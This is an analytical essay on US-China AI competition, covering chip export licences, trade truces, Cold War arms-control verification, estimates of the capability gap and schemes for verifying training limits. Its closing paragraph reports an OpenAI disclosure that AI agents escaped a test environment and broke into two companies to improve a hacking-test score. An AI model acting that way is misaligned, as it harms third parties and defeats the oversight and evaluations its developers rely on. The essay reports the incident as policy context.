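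US licences for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026 may be an ambiguous sign of goodwill to Beijing. They are a large concession if computing power decides the AI race, and a US government bent on keeping China down might be expected to refuse them. But such a government would also have had other reasons to grant them.

Profit was one motive for the sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months to sell H200 chips to China. He told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department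 Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people say that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. None of this proves that Nvidia bought the policy, but Beijing could still suspect that the licences reveal more about Nvidia's influence than about Washington's intentions towards China.

The other reason was to keep Chinese laboratories dependent on American chips. A laboratory that builds its software around Nvidia's chips has less reason to buy from Huawei, and Washington can stop the supply later. Lutnick had given this as a reason for selling the H20.

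Suppose a trustworthy American government would license the chips nine times in ten and an untrustworthy one eight times in ten. If Beijing initially put the probability that Washington was trustworthy at 0.30, a license should raise it to 0.33 by the updating formula given earlier. If dependence is the main motive for the sale, the sale could even reduce trust, because an untrustworthy government might be more eager to sell. If it would license the chips eight times in ten and a trustworthy one only six, the probability should fall from 0.30 to 0.24.

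Beijing's own behaviour fits the suspicious reading. It restricted H200 imports and told companies to use domestic processors. By November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on "a paucity of orders" while China built its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping to China, after selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter.

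Beijing's refusal may have been meant to protect its chip industry, which it would want to do even if it trusted Washington completely, so Washington should learn almost nothing from it either. China's sales of rare earths, which look cooperative, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Cheap and reliable magnets help American factories, but they also earn money for Chinese refiners and discourage anyone else from opening a refinery.

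Chip controls are no easier to interpret than chip sales. If a trustworthy Washington, worried about Chinese military AI, would restrict chips 80% of the time and an untrustworthy one 95% of the time, a new restriction should lower Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington is trustworthy only from 30% to 27%. Chinese officials seem to treat each restriction as much stronger evidence than that. They may think a trustworthy Washington would seldom have imposed the controls, and chip sales will not settle that disagreement over the 80% figure.

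### The truce in 2026

The presidents met again several times in 2026, and trade officials extended the truce for shorter and shorter periods. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed on a $30 billion reciprocal tariff-reduction arrangement and a trade council, according to Mint. They also extended the truce, but only from 10 November to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, reports Bessent's assessment that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products.

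On 9 November Beijing confirmed that it would extend its pause on rare-earth controls to January. On 16 November, days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries, saying it wanted to stop them getting round existing restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion".

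Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, offered a less sinister explanation in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He said domestic pressure and struggles between departments were driving American policy. The evidence supports him. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting of the rule, which the Commerce Department would normally write itself. A week later Trump helped Huang, a leading opponent of strict chip controls, regain the job at Nvidia that he had lost in a scandal days before the rule appeared. Kydd's game gives each state one type and one choice, but Beijing was watching several American officials push for different policies. If Chen is right, the rule is weaker evidence of hostility, but any American promise is also less reassuring, because the official who makes it may lose the next struggle.

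Beijing did not carry out its threat at once. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban for two months, to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had extended a pause and kept its system of export controls.

A day later the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies it accused of building too many factories. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) gives the rate for most Chinese goods as 20 per cent, rising to 40 per cent if Beijing does not address the complaint. The 20 per cent includes tariffs Washington imposed earlier in 2026 over forced labour. If China's existing rate is the higher of the two in force, 12.5 per cent, the real increase is 7.5 points. Ruberry's *US tariffs target Chinese 'overcapacity'* (2026) gave the same figure three months earlier.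 The proposal also exempts some products to honour American commitments under a joint Board of Trade. These limits make it milder than the headline rate, but Beijing asked Washington to return to talks and reserved the right to respond.

The new tariffs were proposed partly because the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The new ones largely replace those tariffs, as The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains. Until the ruling in February 2026, Beijing had bargained over tariffs that turned out to be illegal, and a president who sincerely wanted to raise or lower them could not be sure that a court would let him. Gorbachev's generals could argue with him about troop cuts but could not ask a court to overturn them.

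At the end of November Washington warned companies that new Chinese regulations could cost them their assets if they obeyed American export controls. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards (Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026)). Beijing also announced export licences for certain robots and their parts from 29 December, according to a German investors' page, *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly helped. Congress is considering two bills to tighten chip exports. Trump and Xi plan to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce expires.

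### The case for interdependence

Trade gives rivals more ways to make gestures and more to lose by cheating. The Soviet Union had little besides weapons and territory to offer the United States, while China can offer magnets, soybean purchases or access to its market, and can adjust the amount of each. This should make it easier to find a first step of the right size, which Kydd's two-round game leaves governments to work out.

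The earlier payoffs can express the second advantage. Suppose that any outcome except mutual cooperation also costs each side trade worth k. The trust threshold, 2/3 without trade, becomes

2 / (3+k)

At a trade level of k = 1, the value is 0.5. An untrustworthy state that would otherwise gain by exploiting a cooperative partner only breaks even at this level and, above it, prefers to cooperate. The rivals could then work together even if neither had become more benign.

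But dependence also gives a rival something to exploit. If a cut-off of chips or magnets adds v to the damage of being exploited, the threshold becomes

(2+v) / (3+k+v)

When v is twice k, the threshold returns to 2/3 and the benefit of trade disappears. Lost soybean sales and more expensive toys count toward k, while a car factory left without magnets, or an AI laboratory cut off from the American chips it has built everything on, counts toward v. For most goods k is probably larger, but for chips and rare earths v may well be.

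The events of 2025 and 2026 support both halves of this argument. In October 2025 Beijing widened its rare-earth controls and Trump threatened another 100 per cent tariff, but both backed down within three weeks. Fear of losing trade is the obvious explanation. The truce also survived the American chip rule of November 2026. Both governments have been working to reduce v. China is turning away Nvidia's chips, and American officials are urging other countries to help them find minerals elsewhere. Each step makes a cut-off less frightening, but it also removes some of the trade that made both sides careful.

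Trade was less effective at preventing small-scale cheating. Washington says China has not eased rare-earth supplies to American companies as promised, and Bessent complained about the farm purchases, but Washington still extended the truce. Ending it would have hurt American farmers and manufacturers too. Partial breaches are harder to punish when interdependence makes a total breakdown so damaging.

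Neither side has made a costly gesture of the kind Gorbachev made. Two-month pauses give up little and expire on their own, so they would not have met Bush's 1989 test of being hard to reverse. The nearest American equivalent was the licensing of 900,000 chips, because the US could not easily get them back once they had arrived in China. That gesture failed because American motives were so mixed.

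*Investing in the Peace* (2001), by Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer, makes the well-known argument that economic ties help states send costly signals of resolve. A government that accepts economic pain shows how much it cares about a dispute, so the rivals can settle it without fighting. China sent such a signal by restricting rare-earth exports in 2025, at some cost to its exporters, and Washington took it seriously. This kind of signal shows that a state will hurt itself to hurt a rival. It may prevent a war, but it is no evidence that the state would return cooperation.

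In the extension of Kydd's game to firms, companies help build trust because an insincere leader is reluctant to mislead them into expensive changes. Nvidia made such a change when it designed the H20 chip for China, and it took a $4.5 billion charge after the US ban of April 2025. Beijing then left 600,000 H200 chips in a warehouse city. Neither government seems to have been very reluctant to let a company's spending go to waste. Firms have since begun to adjust, and Nvidia no longer counts on licensed chip sales to China in its forecasts.

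Trade does help trust in one respect, because some pledges can be checked by counting. Customs officers can count soybeans as satellites counted missile silos, and Bessent could say which pledge China was keeping and which it was not. A promise to ease the supply of rare earths is vaguer, and an understanding between two presidents about future chip controls is vaguer still. Negotiators who want trade to build trust would do better to promise specific tonnages and numbers of licences.

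### The countries in between

The Cold War superpowers could settle missile cuts largely between themselves, but trade controls always involved other countries. From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated theirs through a committee known as CoCom, which for some years restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* shows how the allies dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, after the Korean War had ended. Britain's trade with China grew from $73.5 million in 1950 to $1.1 billion in 1970, while the American embargo lasted until 1971. When Jimmy Carter withheld grain from the Soviet Union in 1980 over Afghanistan, Argentina sold it grain instead.

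Third countries mattered during the Cold War too, but they now hold parts of the technology itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Japan makes other essential equipment. In 2023, after American pressure, both countries added controls of their own. If Washington promised Beijing access to better chipmaking tools, it could do little to keep that promise without licences from the Dutch and Japanese governments. If either government relaxed its controls, American restrictions would be much less effective.

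Even a simple sale of H200 chips to China depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing claims the island, and the United States and China could go to war over it. In the Gulf, the concern is who uses the chips after they arrive. In May 2025 Trump agreed to large sales to the United Arab Emirates, whose main AI company, G42, had already promised to phase out Chinese equipment. If an Emirati data centre rented computing power to a Chinese laboratory, it would defeat an American restriction without shipping any chips to China.

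Washington responded with its November 2026 rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that American suppliers need a licence whenever they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The limit is about what 750 H200 chips can deliver, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences for the chips themselves, because Washington thinks dealers there are likely to pass them on. Operators that already serve Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days.

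This makes the world look bipolar again on paper, since an American regulator can reach a data centre in Malaysia, but the regulator relies on local operators to disclose their customers and on governments to care. Washington has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. It has also proposed its new tariffs on four of the five, and on the European Union, Japan and Taiwan. CoCom worked best when allies felt threatened and worst when they felt Washington was sacrificing their trade to its own policy, so tariffs seem a poor way to hold such a coalition together.

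A promise that depends on third countries is less likely to be kept, and breaking it does less damage to trust, but keeping it builds just as much. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a trustworthy Washington would always try to keep a promise about chips and an untrustworthy one would try only one time in five. Suppose also that keeping the promise requires the cooperation of two other governments, each of which cooperates eight times in ten. If Beijing sees the promise kept, its belief that Washington is trustworthy rises from 0.30 to 0.68, as it would if only two countries were involved. If it sees the promise broken, its belief should fall to 0.15 and not to zero, because the Dutch or the Taiwanese may have been responsible. An untrustworthy Washington could therefore blame them for a promise it never tried to keep.

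Beijing will accept the excuse only if it believes that Washington did not arrange the failure. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, citing its own concerns about the company's management. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of parts until the Busan truce eased the dispute. Dutch court papers made public about two weeks before the truce showed that American officials had told The Hague, months before the takeover, that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to stay off the American blacklist. The Dutch may well have had their own reasons, but Beijing was unlikely to see Washington as blameless.

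## Counting missiles and estimating AI capability

Customs officers can count the chips that enter China, but they can't tell how capable the models trained on them will be. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a milder version of this problem when they first limited nuclear missiles. Each worried about the damage the other could do, but nobody could observe that, so they limited missile launchers, which satellites could photograph.

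### What the 1972 agreement counted

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One limited missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for five years, meaning silos for long-range land-based missiles and missile tubes on submarines. Neither side could start building another silo after 1 July 1972. But under the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, each side could put better missiles in its existing launchers.

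Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The negotiators settled on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and sensors. Each side also promised not to deliberately hide launchers from the other's satellites, according to the copy of the agreement in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*.

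Satellites had already shown their value by disproving the "missile gap", a feared Soviet lead in long-range missiles. In 1960 American agencies' forecasts of how many such missiles the Soviet Union would have ready by the middle of 1961 ranged from about 50 to about 200. Khrushchev's boasts encouraged the higher figures, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the danger. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant that the United States was ahead.

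Even silos caused arguments. After 1972, American analysts spotted new Soviet silos that might have been illegal launchers. Moscow said they were launch control centres, and Washington eventually accepted this, although the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the case among alleged Soviet violations.

The greater difficulty was that satellites could not show what was inside a silo. In 1970 the United States had begun fitting missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers and the United States with more warheads. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, defended this arrangement, arguing that without it a growing Soviet lead in launchers might soon have threatened the American lead in warheads. The notes also conceded that the Soviet Union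 might never have planned to build more launchers, in which case signing the freeze revealed little about its intentions.

A November 1975 paper held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still lists checking for multiple warheads among the issues the United States considered unresolved. The 1979 SALT II treaty avoided the problem with a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile. The Soviet Union agreed to count all the silos in two Ukrainian missile fields this way, although some held single-warhead missiles. The rule overstated the Soviet multiple-warhead force, but both governments could apply it using evidence they could observe.

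### The dispute over DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Anyone could download it, and it performed nearly as well as the best American models. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, because investors had read that DeepSeek trained its models for under $6 million.

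That figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model R1 was built on. It covered renting 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had made to comply with American limits, for the final training run. DeepSeek had said the figure left out earlier research and failed experiments. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that the company had spent more than $1 billion on servers and had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of several kinds. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000 and acknowledged that it had also used older Nvidia chips in preparatory work.

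These figures hardly contradict each other, since one is the cost of a training run, another of a company, and the third of the last step. But a reader asking whether American chip controls had failed could pick whichever figure supported their view. The legality of DeepSeek's chips was also disputed. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of banned chips, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

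Outsiders can estimate the compute used in R1's final training run fairly well, because DeepSeek published the model and described its training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts it at 4×10²⁴ operations, an estimate it labels "confident". That is about a fifth of its figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, yet R1 scores far higher on Epoch's capability index (139 against 126). Epoch lists the training compute of most leading American models of 2025 as unknown or speculative, because their developers publish neither the models nor the details of their training. During the Cold War the closed society was harder to measure, but the most secretive AI developers are often American, and Beijing has less public evidence about their training than Washington has about DeepSeek's.

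### Smuggled chips and borrowed answers

Smuggled chips don't appear in customs records, so their number has to be estimated. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low estimate would matter little, but the high one would be enough to equip several very large data centres.

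Estimates of China's total stock have to include smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, put the total in 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. It counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about a million rented through foreign cloud services. The institute favours tighter controls, so it has an interest in a high figure for smuggling and renting. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses the chips it has without rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

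Even the unit is debatable, because an H100-equivalent compares chips by their peak calculations per second and ignores memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes those factors, but 2.6-fold when it counted calculations alone (*Our latest work*).

Chinese companies may also misstate what hardware they use. A company that used banned chips would want to hide them, and one that wanted to please Beijing might exaggerate what it had done with Chinese chips. Meituan, a delivery company, claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim was technically plausible, along with leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about DeepSeek's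 computing resources.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, weakens the link between chips and capability. A laboratory that collects millions of answers from a stronger model gets some of the benefit of chips it never owned. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). When Americans accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, of distillation and of training on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand, China's embassy called the claims entirely unfounded (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026). Neither government can easily prove its case to the other,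 because the American companies that say they are the victims hold the records of who asked which questions.

The Institute for Progress has estimated how much distillation narrows the American lead. As Heffernan summarises it, the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should put its models 13 months ahead, but the observed lead is about 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation. The 13-month figure assumes that effective compute at the frontier grows about 13-fold a year. If it grew sixfold, the expected lead would be nearly 19 months, and if it grew thirtyfold, about 10. Good engineers and uncounted chips could also explain part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats both distillation and talent as ways for companies with little compute to keep up, so it seems too early to attribute the whole shortfall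 to distillation.

### How many months behind

Several organisations try to measure the gap directly by testing models. Epoch combines results from many tests into its capability index, and Barry applies the same method to hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The American government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the overall scores. Financial analysts have their own measure of the gap, which appears in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

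| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, many tests | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, from any country | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own data on the same model | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
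| CAISI and the UK institute, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and leading American models, hacking only | 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2 |
| Barry | Best open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Top scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles | 3 per cent |

The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement over V4 Pro. On three mathematics competitions it scored 96 or 97 per cent, close to the 96 to 100 per cent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scores on those tests are nearly all high, so they can't show much of a gap. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make CAISI's estimate of 8 months more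 credible than DeepSeek's estimate of 2.

CAISI then estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved, treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each 200-point increase on its scale triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Percentage gaps are much less informative. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, because the top American and Chinese models had 1,503 and 1,464 points. The zero on that scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the lead to 1.6 per cent without any change in the models. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

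A lag in months is easier to understand, but new models come out only at intervals, so analysts must decide how to estimate capability between releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways. Suppose a Chinese model scores 800 today, and American models scored 780 eight months ago and 850 five months ago. The lag is eight months if the analyst uses the American model that scored just below the Chinese one, five if the analyst uses the one that scored just above it, and about seven if the analyst draws a line between the two. CAISI fits trend lines, the method that scaling01 prefers.

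All of these estimates cover only released models, so they miss any better model a company holds back. The rankings also change quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models.

By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and better American defences against distillation. If distillation explains half of how China has caught up, those defences should widen the gap. But the two measures took effect at about the same time, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its scoring, so the wider gap on its index does not show which cause mattered. The article also presented Barry's figure, which covers hacking,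 as a gap in general intelligence.

### Four things a rival could count

| Quantity | How a rival could learn it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, customs data, pictures of data centres | Smuggled and rented chips, and how well engineers use them |
| Training compute | Company reports, or estimates from a published model | Better algorithms and distilled answers |
| Model scores | Tests of released models | Unreleased models and untested abilities |
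| Deployed systems | Procurement notices, spying, use in a war | Most of what armies and companies run on their own networks |

Chips are the closest equivalent to missile launchers, and researchers have used pictures to estimate the computing capacity of a Chinese data centre. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers counted and measured the cooling units, worked out how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate the site's electrical power. They checked the result against the substation and backup generators. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 170 megawatts for computing and capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 per cent of that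 at the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

The power estimate is based on features visible in overhead photographs, while the chip estimate is based mainly on Huawei's sales. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Huawei's for the same electricity. If Horinger secretly held those chips, it would have the equivalent of some 200,000 H100s, and the photographs would look the same. Analysts counting Soviet silos had a similar problem, because photographs of a silo didn't show how many warheads its missile carried.

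People counting missiles during the Cold War did not have to account for algorithmic efficiency. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a chip becomes more useful after its owner buys it. Suppose that two states hold equal numbers of chips, and that efficiency improves threefold a year in one and sixfold a year in the other. After two years, the first state's chips do 9 times as much useful work as they did at the start, and the second's do 36 times as much. The second state then has four times the effective compute of the first, and a count of chips would not reveal the difference. It reached the first state's level about nine months earlier, a lead as large as most estimates of the whole gap between American and Chinese models.

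It is unclear whether anyone could distinguish a threefold annual gain in the efficiency of language models from a sixfold one. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The spread partly reflects different definitions, but a government that had to choose among these estimates would face the problem American agencies had with Soviet missiles in 1960, without the prospect of satellite images to resolve it.

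The two countries may improve at similar rates, and I expect the real difference to be smaller than in the example. Scientists in both read the same papers, and Chinese companies publish many of their methods and models. A secret advantage in algorithms would also be hard to keep because employees change jobs. But neither government can confirm the other's rate of improvement, and a laboratory with a decisive new method would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

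### Checking a limit on training

Proposals for checking an AI agreement mostly focus on chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is hopeful about this approach. Training the most capable models takes huge, expensive buildings, and many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas every controlled nuclear item has at least six manufacturers. A registry could give each advanced chip an identity, and auditors could randomly check that chips are where their owners claim.

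Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a stricter system. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Other states would verify each step.

| Check | What it could detect | What it would disclose | Weak point |
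|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Large data centres and their power | Little that is not already visible | Cannot show who uses the chips or for what |
| Chip registry and audits | Chips that have gone missing | Locations, including military ones | Misses chips smuggled before it began |
| Coded messages that a chip must answer in time | Chips that are busy when they should be free | Almost nothing about the work | Cannot distinguish forbidden work from other work |
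| Monitoring devices that tell training from use | Forbidden training runs | Depends on the design | The rival may have tampered with the device |
| Full access to all work on the chips | Nearly any violation at the site | Commercial and military secrets | Few governments would accept it |
| Chips switched off under inspection | Any use at the site | Very little | The owner loses the income from the chips |

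No two rival governments have yet had to rely on any of these methods to assess each other's AI. Belfield and Barnett cite designs and technical studies. Judging by the Cold War, details such as the purpose of a silo cause trouble only once somebody has to decide them.

In the earlier formula, inspections lowered the trust threshold only if the secrets they revealed were worth less than a third of a payoff unit. The coded messages would easily meet that condition because they reveal hardly anything, but for the same reason they detect little. Switching the chips off protects secrets, but the formula counts lost income the same way as lost secrets. Monitoring devices look like the best compromise if engineers can make them trustworthy to both sides, but that is the least proven part of the plan.

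Barnett acknowledges that such a system would fail if states refused to open military data centres or if developers learned to train one model across many small sites. A finished model also cannot be recalled. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, so no state could prove that it had deleted every copy. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

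Efficiency gains would also weaken the limit. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, still enough to fill a building that satellites could find. If it grew sixtyfold a year, the run would need only 28. SALT's negotiators faced a similar problem when the American Minuteman III missile put three warheads in a silo that had held one. That tripling happened once per silo, but on the lowest estimate Barnett cites, the amount an AI chip can do triples every year.

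### Trust when the readings are poor

Treaties have survived imperfect measurement. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union for Reagan, thought verification was good enough if it caught any militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, Washington and Beijing would need to be confident of spotting a secret training run large enough to matter, but they would not need to know each other's exact capability. Horinger suggests they could find such a run at a new, dedicated site. They could not be confident of finding one that used rented, smuggled or military chips.

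Poor measurement weakens the evidence that Kydd's theory depends on. Suppose a state initially estimates a 0.3 probability that its rival is trustworthy, and that trustworthy states keep an agreement while untrustworthy ones cheat. A good instrument reports compliance for 95 per cent of states that comply and 10 per cent of those that cheat. A favourable report should raise the estimate to 0.80, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 0.02. With a poor instrument, which reports compliance for 60 per cent of states that comply and 40 per cent of those that cheat, the estimate should rise only to 0.39 or fall only to 0.22. Even a favourable report would leave it below the trust threshold of 0.67.

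Repeating the test with the poor instrument is of limited help. Passing the threshold would take four favourable reports in a row, which an honest state would get only 13 per cent of the time.

Errors in estimating AI capability also make agreements harder to enforce. Cartels have the same problem when members cannot see each other's output, only a market price that also falls when customers buy less. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that such a cartel may have to start a price war when the price falls, even if nobody cheated, because members would otherwise cheat freely. The US and China would have a similar choice if they relied on test scores. They could retaliate against sudden advances, including some that came from honest discoveries, or excuse every advance and let cheating go unpunished.

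A government that restrained its AI development would also get little credit for it. American analysts could count the tanks that Gorbachev withdrew. If a Chinese or American laboratory cancelled a training run, the rival would see only that no model had appeared, which also happens when a run fails or a company keeps its product secret. The government would give up as much as if its rival could observe the restraint, but would earn less trust.

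People tend to be afraid when measurements leave room for doubt. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that tests have consistently placed China behind, yet Americans keep finding other reasons to think it is winning, such as its supply of electricity or engineers. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks the problem is mostly psychological. The missile gap partly supports her, since officials then also feared a rival who was behind. But that fear faded once the photographs came in, so better evidence can reduce fear when it measures the thing people are afraid of.

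The measurements are also part of the problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so a decision about safety depends on the size of that lead. In April 2026, a six-month slowdown would have left the Americans two months ahead of V4 Pro on CAISI's figures and four months behind it on DeepSeek's. CAISI's estimate is better, but Beijing cannot fully check it because some of the tests are kept private to prevent developers from training on them.

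## AI companies as senders of signals in 2026

A laboratory that cancels a training run gets no credit abroad for restraint unless it announces the decision. In 2026 the best-known American calls for restraint in AI came from the companies that build it, while the president rejected the idea. Chinese officials had to decide what these calls revealed about the US government. US officials had the opposite problem with Chinese companies, which many Americans assume do what their government wants.

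### Four ways to make a promise expensive

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will hurt the sender if it fails to follow through. The report describes four kinds of cost. A sender can tie its own hands with a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to abandon. It can take on costs at the start that it cannot recover, for instance by building test facilities. It can accept continuing costs, such as accounting for how its data centres use their chips. Or it can take on initial costs that it may later recoup, for instance by building a model whose workings are easier to interpret.

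CSET applied the idea of costly signals to companies as well as governments. Anthropic held back its Claude model until a competitor released a comparable one, and CSET treated the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid a hurried race. But CSET also warned that companies' interests may conflict with those of their home countries. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that costly signals work differently now than in the Cold War, and that they can be powerful when governments and companies send the same message.

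CSET's definition is looser than Kydd's, because friendly and hostile senders might both make a promise even if breaking it would do them serious harm.

### The calls for a slower pace

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a hacking test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. He later said AI development might have to be paced so that society had time to adapt.

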